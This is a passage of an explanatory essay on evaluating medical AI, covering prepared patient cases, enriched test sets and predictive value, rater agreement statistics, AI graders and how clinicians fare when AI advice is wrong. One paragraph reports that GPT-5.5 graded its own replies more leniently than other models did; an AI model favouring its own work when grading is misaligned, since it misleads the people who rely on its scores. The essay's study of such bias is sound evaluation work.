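The Oxford-led study by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine*, shows how much work goes into such cases. Three doctors drafted ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors then listed the conditions to consider in each. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and history, so that participants would have to pick out what mattered, as they would at home. After pilot tests, the researchers rewrote the cases to address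 the participant as "you".

They then had four kinds of respondent answer the same two questions.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, with the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| AI playing a patient who consults an AI | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with AI | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without AI | Odds 1.76 times those of people with AI | No clear difference from people with AI |

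The AI working alone had an easier task than the AI talking to people. It received a complete account that doctors had written and checked, while the participants had to decide what to type. The score of 94.9% therefore shows what the models could do with a good summary of the case, which a member of the public with a headache doesn't have.

The transcripts show that the conversations fell well short of this. In those the researchers read closely, fewer than half of the people who first left out symptoms added any later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply. One person seems to have withheld information to test the model's suggestions. The models also made mistakes. One focused on a mention of Saudi Arabia that had little to do with the case, and another recommended an incomplete American phone number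 and the Australian emergency number to someone in a British study.

Simulated patients did not reproduce this behaviour. They went through each case ten times with each model, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, they chose the right care every time or the wrong care every time. Real people varied much more. How well the simulated patients named conditions in a case was also unrelated to how well people did, so a developer could not have relied on the simulations to find the cases where people would have trouble.

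Whether AI appeared to do harm also depended on the question. People with AI were clearly worse at naming conditions but about as good at choosing the level of care, which probably matters more to a patient. The question about conditions may also have been a little unfair to people with AI. An answer counted as correct if any condition on a participant's list matched the doctors' list, so longer lists had a better chance. If a chatbot had just told someone to see a doctor, they may have seen little reason to write a long list.

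Cases written to have clear answers can also be unrepresentative of real patients. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions that people can describe in ordinary words, and revised the cases until trained professionals would find the right choice unambiguous. Scoring would be very difficult without this, but many real patients have symptoms that doctors disagree about. Participants also weren't frightened or in pain. The researchers accept that results could differ for rare conditions or unusual symptoms, and they recommend moving to more realistic tests only once models do well on prepared cases.

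The choice of cases can change the size of an effect. In the rheumatology trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, the students' share of correct diagnoses was 45 percentage points higher with AI. The reported percentages imply three cases per student. In one of them, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85% of students with AI got the diagnosis right and nobody without AI did. Without that case, the gap would still be about 25 points, but almost half of the reported effect depends on one disease that students were very unlikely to recognise by themselves.

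These two studies differ in too many ways to show that AI helps medical students but not the public. The students knew which details mattered and had a diagnosis to find, and nearly all had used language models before. The studies also used different models and cases. The safest conclusion is that a result from prepared cases applies to similar cases and users, so a hospital should check how well its own match those in the study before relying on the result.

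### When the test contains too many sick patients

Disease is usually far more common in prepared sets of cases than in a clinic. If 0.5% of the people who come for screening have a disease, a test would need 20,000 ordinary cases to include 100 people with it. Most researchers therefore add positive cases, often until half of the set is positive.

This changes what a positive result means. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. If *p* is the proportion of people who have the disease, then:

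positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Suppose a reader, with or without AI, has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a test set of 1,000 patients, half of whom have the disease, the reader flags 450 of the 500 sick patients and 50 of the 500 healthy ones. Of the 500 positive results, 450 are right, so the positive predictive value is 90%.

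Now suppose the same reader screens 10,000 people, of whom 0.5% have the disease. The reader flags 45 of the 50 sick people, but also 995 of the 9,950 healthy ones. Only 45 of the 1,040 positive results are right, or about 4%, even though the reader is as skilled as before. To get back to a positive predictive value of 90%, the reader would need a specificity of about 99.95%.

A report that gives only "accuracy" or positive predictive value from an enriched set can therefore be very misleading. A clinic can correct for this by putting the reported sensitivity and specificity into the formula along with its own rate of disease. If the report doesn't give the mix of cases, the clinic can't check.

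This correction assumes that people read cases the same way when disease is rare, and there is good evidence that they don't. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. People seem to need stronger evidence to report something they rarely see.

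Test conditions can also make people look worse. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists read an enriched set that included mammograms they had already read in the clinic. They had performed better overall in the clinic and had differed less from one another. They may have taken more care when a patient's health depended on the answer. Because test-set scores can be either too high or too low, no simple adjustment can convert them into clinical scores.

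The case mix in the chatbot study by Bean and colleagues was also unlike ordinary life. Of the ten scenarios, one described a bleed around the brain and another a blood clot in the lungs, but most people who ask a chatbot about a headache or chest pain have something much less serious. The study can show whether people recognise an emergency when they read about one, but not how many unnecessary ambulance calls would result if millions of people used a chatbot.

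Researchers can get around the problem in two main ways. They can hide a small number of known cases in people's normal work, as Evans and colleagues did, though this takes months. They can also run the trial on everyone who comes to the clinic, as in the large Swedish trial of AI in mammography, but this requires a very large number of patients.

### Realism and control

Researchers usually have to give up some control to make a task more realistic. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was designing a cybersecurity study and worried that the simulated networks might not be realistic enough: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" But real attackers can choose among many methods, and a study that allowed all of them would be almost impossible to score. Another interviewee said that researchers have to restrict a misuse scenario to study it at all,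 and warned that finding no uplift along one route doesn't rule it out along the others.

In medicine, the obvious way to make tasks more realistic is to replace prepared cases with people's own health problems. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that did this through a Google Health app in the United States from November 2025 to May 2026. Participants used AI to prepare for a real upcoming appointment, so they didn't have to imagine symptoms or pick them out of a text. But with real patients, there are no right answers that doctors agreed on beforehand, so researchers have to judge success in other ways. The comparison group used a chatbot with minimal instructions, so the trial can show whether a more structured assistant is better than a plain chatbot, but not whether either is better than preparing without AI.

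Choosing an outcome involves a similar compromise. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that some measures are easy to attribute to the AI, while others, such as deaths, matter more to patients but have many other causes. The more important outcomes also tend to be rarer. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 50% to 60%, a trial needs fewer than 400 people in each group. It needs nearly 150,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 1% to 0.9%.

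Realistic studies also take time, and models change quickly. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the median randomized trial tested a model that had come out 21 months earlier. For preprints, which researchers post before journal review, the median was three months. A hospital will therefore rarely find careful evidence about the model it is thinking of buying, though it may find weaker evidence.

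Four new frontier models also came out during the laboratory trial, which took a team of four more than a year to set up and carry out. Money was less of an obstacle. The METR essay puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. The essay proposes running a thorough trial about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on every new model.

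This seems to be the most practical way to combine the two kinds of study, but it has two weaknesses. First, it requires that a company can strengthen a model's safeguards after release if a later trial finds a problem, which is impossible once anyone can download the model. Second, the relationship between test scores and laboratory results may change. If future models are much better at interpreting photographs of an experiment, for example, the same score on a written test could correspond to far more practical help than it did in 2025.

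Evaluations of medical tools and dangerous capabilities should both begin with cheap, controlled tests, but the meaning of the results depends on the decision. For a medical tool, poor results on prepared cases are a good reason to stop, since real patients will probably be harder. Good results only justify a more realistic test. For a dangerous capability, poor results on written tasks are reassuring and can end the testing, while good results call for more work.

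### Checking whether a task leaves out the hard part

A simple way to check a task is to list the steps of the real job and mark whether participants did each one, researchers did it for them, or nobody did it. The table shows this breakdown for the three main studies.

| Study | What the researchers supplied | What participants did not have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Clear questions with known answers | Carry out the work physically |
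| Hong and colleagues | A laboratory, materials and separate goals | Obtain materials, or run the stages as one project |
| Bean and colleagues | A written account of the symptoms | Notice their own symptoms, or decide while ill or frightened |

Leaving a step out of the task matters only if that step affects how much the AI helps. A study of diagnostic accuracy would hardly change if doctors didn't have to type up their diagnoses. It would change more if they didn't have to get a confused patient to explain what happened, because everything the AI suggests depends on that explanation. People who do the job can usually say which steps go wrong most often, and incident reports may show steps they have stopped noticing.

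An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking specialists and decision-makers, before a study begins, how well its tasks represent the real problem. Parry and colleagues did something similar for the laboratory trial by asking forecasters how different results would change their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Most forecasters also thought that success on the laboratory tasks would correlate closely with the ability to construct an influenza virus.

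Recording such judgements in advance makes it harder for people to dismiss the tasks as unrealistic just because they dislike the result, but it doesn't show that the judgements are right. Most of these forecasters had greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, and they could be equally wrong about what success there means. Their answers are more useful for finding missing steps than for estimating how much those steps matter.

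Researchers can also give the task to people known to be good at the real job. If experienced staff do no better than beginners, the task probably leaves out whatever makes the experienced staff good. The virology questions that Zhang and colleagues used give some reason for concern. Novices with AI outscored expert virologists on them, although the novices had more time, and those novices probably couldn't take over the virologists' laboratory work. The questions may measure useful knowledge, but they can't measure everything a virologist knows how to do.

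Researchers can check this most directly by varying the suspected hard part within the study. A hospital testing a diagnostic chatbot could give half of its doctors a written summary of each case and have the other half interview an actor playing the patient. If the chatbot helps only the doctors who received the summary, a trial that used written cases alone would have overestimated its value on the ward.

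## Scoring the results when expert raters disagree

Researchers can't check the quality of a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager or a doctor's treatment plan the way they could check whether a participant's cells had grown in the laboratory trial, so they ask experts to score it. Experts often disagree. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, write that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more.

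The effect of disagreement on a study depends on why the raters disagree. If they are inconsistent, their errors tend to cancel out over many items, but the noise can hide a real difference between two systems. If they hold different standards, the result depends on who was on the panel. The usual agreement statistics don't distinguish these two problems.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater reliability (consistency between raters) is percentage agreement, the share of items that two raters score identically. It can be high by chance. Two raters who each called a random 95% of replies safe, without reading them, would still agree on about 90%.

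Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge two sets of 100 chatbot replies. In each set they disagree about ten replies, and each rater calls five of those ten "unsafe."

| | Mixed set | Mostly safe set |
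|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "safe" | 45 | 90 |
| Both raters say "unsafe" | 45 | 0 |
| The raters disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the mostly safe set, each rater calls 95 replies safe. Chance agreement is therefore 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. The raters agree 90% of the time, slightly less than chance, so kappa is negative, even though they agree just as often in the mixed set. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people who scored the form of legal summaries gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11.

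*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, when one outcome makes up more than about 60% of the items. AC1 uses a lower estimate of chance agreement in such cases, so it stays high in the mostly safe set. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that AC1 measures something different from kappa and isn't simply a corrected version of it. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, the usual thresholds for kappa don't apply to AC1 either.

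In the mostly safe set, at least one rater judged each of ten replies unsafe, but the raters didn't agree on any of them. For a safety test, this is the most important fact in the table, yet a reader who saw only the AC1 of 0.89 could conclude that all was well. The three rows of counts are more informative than any of the coefficients and take up little space in a report.

Kappa in its basic form treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as no better than one between 1 and 5. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the items and not between raters or chance:

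ICC = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The ICC also falls when the items are very similar in quality. Suppose the quality of the replies has a variance of 1, and differences between raters plus chance add another 1. The ICC is then 1 ÷ 2, or 0.50. If better models produce replies that are nearly all good, with a variance of 0.1, the same raters working just as carefully will have an ICC of 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.09.

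The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has several versions, and a report should state which one it uses. If one rater scores three replies 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the ICC is 1.00 for consistency but 0.67 for absolute agreement. If a reply needs a 4 to pass, the first rater passes one reply and the second passes two. Absolute agreement is the better measure for a study with a pass mark because it takes the gap between the raters' scores into account.

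Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that alpha works with any number of raters, allows for missing scores and can treat near misses as smaller disagreements. By common conventions, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is excellent, while an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. James notes that researchers dispute such fixed thresholds. The examples above show one reason to be wary of them, which is that the same raters can meet or miss a threshold depending on the mix of items.

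### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how closely psychiatrists agree when they rate chatbot replies. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Two factors concerned harm, and the others included correctness, empathy and "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly the chatbot explains its limits.

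Agreement was still poor. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about suicide than about ADHD. Their scores differed from the average for each reply by 0.598 points on suicide and 0.461 on ADHD, a statistically significant difference but only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. The abstract ranks suicide and self-harm as the most divisive subjects, but in the detailed results, replies about hallucinations were slightly more divisive (0.602). The small difference and the hallucination result weaken the evidence that experts disagree most when the stakes are highest.

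Much of the disagreement about boundaries came from one psychiatrist, Rater C, who gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A's scores were spread across 3, 4 and 5, and Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Rater A scored as 4. A rater whose scores hardly vary can pull an agreement coefficient towards zero, however the others score. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), for example, kappa was exactly zero where one annotator chose the same answer every time.

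In interviews afterwards, Rater C said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict between clinical philosophies that better measurement could not resolve.

The rubric may be more to blame. A 2 meant the reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A reply that recommended seeing a doctor but never mentioned being an AI fits neither description. Raters A and C may have noticed the same things in such a reply but handled the gap in the rubric differently.

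Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the paper describes as worse than chance. A consistent gap between generous and strict raters is enough to make alpha negative, so this value doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders. The slightly positive ICC suggests that their rankings agreed a little.

The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the scale for its two harm factors, severity and likelihood. In the discussion of the results, a high score means more potential harm. Rater C gave the highest average scores on both factors, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, so the paper concludes that Rater C considered the replies more dangerous than the other raters did. But in the appendix, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, and the psychiatrists had these descriptions on screen as they worked. Rater C therefore probably saw less potential harm in the replies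 than the other two raters did. This undermines the paper's claim that Rater C was consistently strict, because Rater C was strict about disclaimers and empathy but lenient about harm.

It also suggests another reason for the low ICCs on harm (0.161 for likelihood and 0.186 for severity). The psychiatrists' average scores on these factors were all between 3.94 and 4.78, so they thought most replies were fairly safe. The replies may have varied too little to produce a high ICC.

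Three raters are too few to show how common each standard is among psychiatrists. Nobody scored the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement may come from raters scoring inconsistently, which would be understandable given that each gave 2,880 scores. Similar gaps between raters appear in other fields, though. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), three raters scored 50 answers about clinical nutrition for safety, and their averages were 4.66, 3.88 and 2.94 out of 5.

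### What averaging can and can't fix

The usual response to disagreement is to have several people score each item and take the average. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of a single rater:

reliability of the average = (*k* × *r*) ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

The psychiatrists' single-rater ICC for all eight factors together was 0.269. For three raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives (3 × 0.269) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.525, which matches the figure in the paper. Five raters would give 0.65. Reaching 0.75 would take nine raters for all eight factors together and 32 for boundaries alone.

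A trial with unreliable scoring also needs more participants. If the raters' errors are random, a trial with a scoring reliability of 0.269 needs roughly 1 ÷ 0.269, or 3.7, times as many participants as one with perfect scoring. Averaging three raters' scores reduces this to about 1.9 times. Extra raters may therefore be cheaper than extra participants, although several scores of the same work don't count as independent observations.

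The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Raters A and C were not interchangeable when they scored boundaries. When A gave a 4 and C gave a 2, their average was 3, a score neither psychiatrist had chosen. In the rubric, a 3 means that the reply includes a partial disclaimer but is still mildly over-directive.

Adding raters makes the average score more precise, but the average still depends on what share of the raters are strict. Suppose strict raters give a typical reply a 2 and lenient raters give it a 4. A panel that is one-quarter strict will average 3.5, and one that is three-quarters strict will average 2.5. If the pass mark is 3, the chatbot passes with the first panel and fails with the second, and enlarging either panel without changing its mix would not change that.

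Comparing two systems is safer if the same raters score both, because a rater who is equally strict with both lowers their averages by the same amount. This doesn't work if a rater's standards favour one system. A chatbot that always mentions being an AI would gain a lot with Rater C and little with Rater A. There is some sign of this in the data, since the psychiatrists disagreed more when scoring GPT-5's replies on boundaries than when scoring any other model's.

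### Doctors' yes-or-no judgements in HealthBench

In HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, physicians answered much narrower questions. For each one, they judged whether a chatbot's reply met one written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion.

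Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. To find out why, Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the answers by source. Differences in physicians' general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, and differences between the criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was residual.

This residual includes real differences between cases as well as disagreement between raters, because the analysis had no separate term for the case. For example, one reply may tell the user to call an ambulance while another doesn't. The paper sometimes treats the whole residual as disagreement.

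The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the residual is disagreement. For yes-or-no answers, the average variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of raters disagree. Pairs disagreed about 22% of the time, so the variance within cases was about 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness leaves nearly 60 percentage points of disagreement. The remaining 20 or so points of the residual are real differences between cases.

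Separately, physicians had agreed on what kind of uncertainty some of the conversations involved. When information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty, making the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty. Perhaps doctors who know the evidence is unclear can at least agree that a good reply should acknowledge it.

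Missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody added the missing information to see whether the physicians would then agree. The criteria may also be part of the explanation. Physicians disagreed most on criteria about seeking more context (in 30.0% of cases), and these criteria probably apply most often to conversations that lack it.

### Why the two studies seem to conflict

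Jafari and colleagues found large differences between raters, while Borgohain and Mariathas found that it hardly mattered which physician gave the answer. The type of scoring partly explains this difference. What a rater thinks a chatbot should be heavily affects a score from 1 to 5 for boundaries, but has much less effect on a yes-or-no answer about whether a reply recommends emergency care.

The 2.4% figure also covers only general strictness. By that measure, Rater C hardly differs from Rater B, with an average of 3.64 over all eight factors compared with B's 3.76, because C's low scores for boundaries and high scores for harm partly cancel out. A small share of variation due to physicians therefore doesn't show that they apply the same standards. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to interpret each criterion differently, the share due to the criteria halved. This suggests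 that personal interpretations matter about three times as much as general strictness.

Overall levels of agreement in the two studies were also closer than they look. The HealthBench physicians answered yes 77% of the time, so chance would produce about 65% agreement. Their agreement of about 78% therefore gives a kappa of a little under 0.4, not very far above the psychiatrists' ICC of 0.269. Borgohain and Mariathas compare their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 from another study of clinicians, but a high ICC means that raters agree, while the 2.4% is the share of variation due to physicians, which is higher when they differ.

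Narrow criteria probably make scoring more consistent, and they make disagreements easier to understand. Researchers could replace the boundaries factor with two questions, whether the reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. Raters A and C would probably agree on both. But someone would still have to decide whether a reply that does only one of these things is good enough. HealthBench gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points, so whoever sets the points makes that decision for the raters. Narrow criteria can also miss problems that nobody thought of in advance.

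### Remedies for disagreement among human raters

The HealthBench results and the psychiatrists' interviews are both reasons to try giving raters more context. Rater B described having to imagine who would receive each reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do". Telling raters the user's age, history and access to care would take little effort and remove some of this guesswork.

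Putting the same details into the user's message would make the test less realistic, since real people often leave out important symptoms, as they did in the Oxford-led experiment with members of the public. Researchers can instead give the details only to the raters. The chatbot then has to answer an incomplete message, and the raters can judge whether its reply was safe for that particular person. The raters may mark the chatbot down for missing details it was never given, so the rubric needs to specify how to score requests for more information.

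Another remedy is adjudication, in which raters discuss the items they disagree on and settle on a single score. Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would have helped, because their psychiatrists still disagreed about what a chatbot ought to do after a calibration session, and further discussion might only have pressured them to conform. Pressure to conform is a reasonable worry, especially when one panel member is senior to the others. But the study didn't try adjudication, and a 90-minute calibration session is not long to learn eight five-point scales.

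Whether discussion helps probably depends on why the raters disagree. If one rater has overlooked a dangerous drug interaction, a colleague can point it out. Discussion can also expose a gap in the rubric. But it is a poor way to decide whether a chatbot must always mention that it is an AI, because that is a policy question. A hospital that plans to use the chatbot is better placed than three raters to answer it, and can write its answer into the rubric. The researchers should still report the raters' original scores, because agreement reached through discussion gives no information about how reliable the scoring was.

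James recommends reporting how widely scores vary as well as an agreement coefficient with its confidence interval. For a safety test, showing the result separately for each rater may be most useful. If a chatbot passes on every rater's scores, the raters' different standards don't affect the decision. If it passes on two raters' scores and fails on the third's, the people making the decision can find out why.

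A report should also state the rule for combining votes, because it affects which mistakes the panel makes. Suppose each of three raters misses 30% of dangerous replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. Under a majority vote, the panel misses 22% of dangerous replies and wrongly flags less than 1% of safe ones. If a single flag is enough, the panel misses only 3% of dangerous replies but wrongly flags 14% of safe ones. A service that answers suicidal users might well accept the extra false alarms. In practice, raters tend to miss some of the same dangerous replies, so a real panel would miss more of them than calculated here.

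Jafari and colleagues also suggest sending the most disputed items for closer review, but these are hard to identify without collecting several ratings of every item. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the length of a reply and the wording of the criterion, but scored only 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. For now, the only dependable way to find out whether experts disagree about a reply is to have more than one of them rate it.

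### AI graders

Because experts' time is expensive, developers increasingly use language models for scoring. These AI graders can now agree with humans as closely as humans agree with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared the model Gemma-4-31B with physicians on the HealthBench judgements. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well one rater's answers match the others', the model scored 0.698 and the physicians scored 0.672.

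So the model is about as good as a physician at predicting other physicians' answers, but this doesn't show that the answers are right. An AI grader that closely matches physicians' individual judgements can still change a system's total score. With Gemma as the grader, one model scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark than OpenAI had reported with its own grader, and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions. On a third set, it scored 6.4 points lower. The two teams may have run the model differently, which could explain some of these differences. Even so, a reader comparing scores from two reports could easily mistake a change of grader for an improvement in the model being tested.

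Using several AI graders doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and tested whether four models recognised that information was missing. The same four models then graded all 200 replies. The models agreed with one another more (kappa 0.65) than two independent clinicians did on a sample of 50 replies (kappa 0.47).

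The four AI graders also approved more of the sample (66% to 84%) than the stricter clinician (52%), who rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four approved. The other clinician approved 70%, and only one AI grader was clearly more lenient than that. The sample was small, and many of the shortened messages broke off mid-word, so the study can't show that AI graders are too lenient in general. But it does show that several can share the same bias. Their agreement then looks like independent confirmation when it isn't, and the Spearman–Brown formula would overestimate the value of adding more graders.

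A model may also grade its own replies more leniently than other models do. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other three models rated 30% of them overconfident. Using their figure moved GPT-5.5 from second place to third.

Detailed rubrics seem to make AI graders more discriminating. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four models grade AI-written treatment plans for 16 imaginary patients with diabetes. Average scores on all seven questions were between 74 and 78 out of 100 without a patient-specific rubric, and 8 to 50 points lower with one. The largest drop was on whether the plan met South Korea's insurance rules, which the models may not have known in detail.

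The rubric also widened the score gap between plans an AI wrote with reference documents and plans written without them, by a factor of 1.8 to 5.1. This doesn't prove that the scoring was more accurate, because the documents probably covered much of what the rubric rewarded, and Baek and colleagues didn't compare the scores with clinicians' own. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence. On 236 replies, AI graders matched human safety labels more closely with a rubric for the specific prompt than with general instructions.

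AI graders have more trouble when a criterion requires clinical judgement. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three AI graders agreed fairly well about whether a reply contained risky wording about doses (alpha 0.70), but poorly about whether it was overconfident (0.27) or raised a risk from a high-alert drug (0.19). According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI graders of clinical notes also tend to miss omissions. This is a serious weakness because most of the severe errors in the test built from real specialist consultations were omissions.

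Researchers need to check an AI grader against several human experts, using a sample from their own study. The sample should contain plenty of unsafe replies, dangerous omissions and cases that divide the experts, because almost any grader would look good on easy cases. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also call for expert-made reference sets, and warn that noise in human ratings can carry over into an AI grader's judgements.

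It also helps to count lenient and strict errors separately. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 agreed with the stricter clinician on 32 of the 50 replies. It was too lenient on 17 of the others and too strict on one. Requiring all four AI graders to approve a reply reduced the lenient errors to eight and raised the strict ones to three. That is probably a good trade for a safety test, although the graders still approved eight replies that the clinician had rejected.

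## Testing how people perform when the AI is wrong

Even if the scoring were perfect, an average over all cases could make a dangerous tool look good. Suppose an AI tool raises accuracy by 5 points on 95% of cases, where its advice is sound, and lowers it by 60 points on the other 5%, where its advice misleads people. The average change is a gain of 1.75 points (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 60).

Among 10,000 patients, the tool would produce 475 more correct decisions on the ordinary cases and 300 fewer on the rest. If a mistake in the second group does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as one in the first, patients as a whole are worse off with the tool. This could easily happen if the unusual patients the tool fails on are also the sickest.

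Many studies would miss how people perform when the AI is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) points out that in studies where people and AI did better together than either did alone, the AI usually had a low error rate. A small random set of cases may not include any failures. If the tool misleads people on 5% of cases, a random set of ten has a 60% chance of containing none of them. Researchers who want to see how people respond to wrong advice therefore have to select cases that contain it or create them.

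### Joint Activity Testing

In 2020, engineers at Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing, a method for testing how people perform when the AI is wrong. The testers first collect cases of increasing difficulty from the relevant field, including some that the AI handles well, some moderately well and some badly. Potential users then work through the cases with and without the AI. The testers score the results and plot the team's performance against the difficulty of the cases on what *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) calls a joint performance graph. Finally, they check whether performance collapses in critical situations, which Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls brittleness.

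The graph shows differences between cases that an average would hide. A second tool that added 1.75 points on every case would have the same average effect as the one described above, but its graph would show no collapse. A hospital that saw both graphs could choose the second tool or ask the maker of the first to redesign it.

In the largest published test of this kind, reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten historical intensive care cases. Participants saw each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic personal details, and rated their concern on a scale of up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

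Participants worked under four conditions: with no AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both the prediction and the annotations. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by the three researchers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct. When the predictions were most misleading, participants did 96% to 120% worse.

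These percentages express the shift in participants' concern as a share of the gap between their average ratings for emergencies and for other patients without AI. They are not changes in accuracy, which could not fall by more than 100%. For example, if participants without AI rated emergencies 7 on average and other patients 4, a 60% improvement would be a shift of 1.8 points in the right direction. A 100% loss would be a shift of 3 points in the wrong direction, so an emergency patient who would have scored 7 would score 4, the average for patients who were not emergencies.

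The loss from the most misleading advice was nearly twice the gain from the best advice, but an average could still look excellent. The middle of each range is a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. If the AI gave its best advice 95% of the time and its most misleading advice the other 5%, the average would be a gain of about 52%. This is only an illustration, because real tools also give plenty of mediocre advice.

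Adding annotations to explain the predictions made no significant difference in this study, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Explanations are a popular remedy because they are supposed to help people tell when a prediction is wrong. Rayo suggests in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. The annotations might have had more effect if the bar had been less prominent.

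The nurse study also complicates a common argument for having both a clinician and an AI review a case. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), whether a second reader makes care safer depends on whether the two readers make their mistakes on different cases. If a clinician misses 10% of emergencies and the AI misses a different 10%, at least one of them notices every emergency. But this assumes that the clinician still notices the same emergencies when working with the AI. In the nurse study, the algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy without AI, so the two seemed to complement each other. But when participants saw the AI's wrong predictions, they got those easy cases wrong. A hospital that tested its staff and its AI separately would have expected the staff to get them right.

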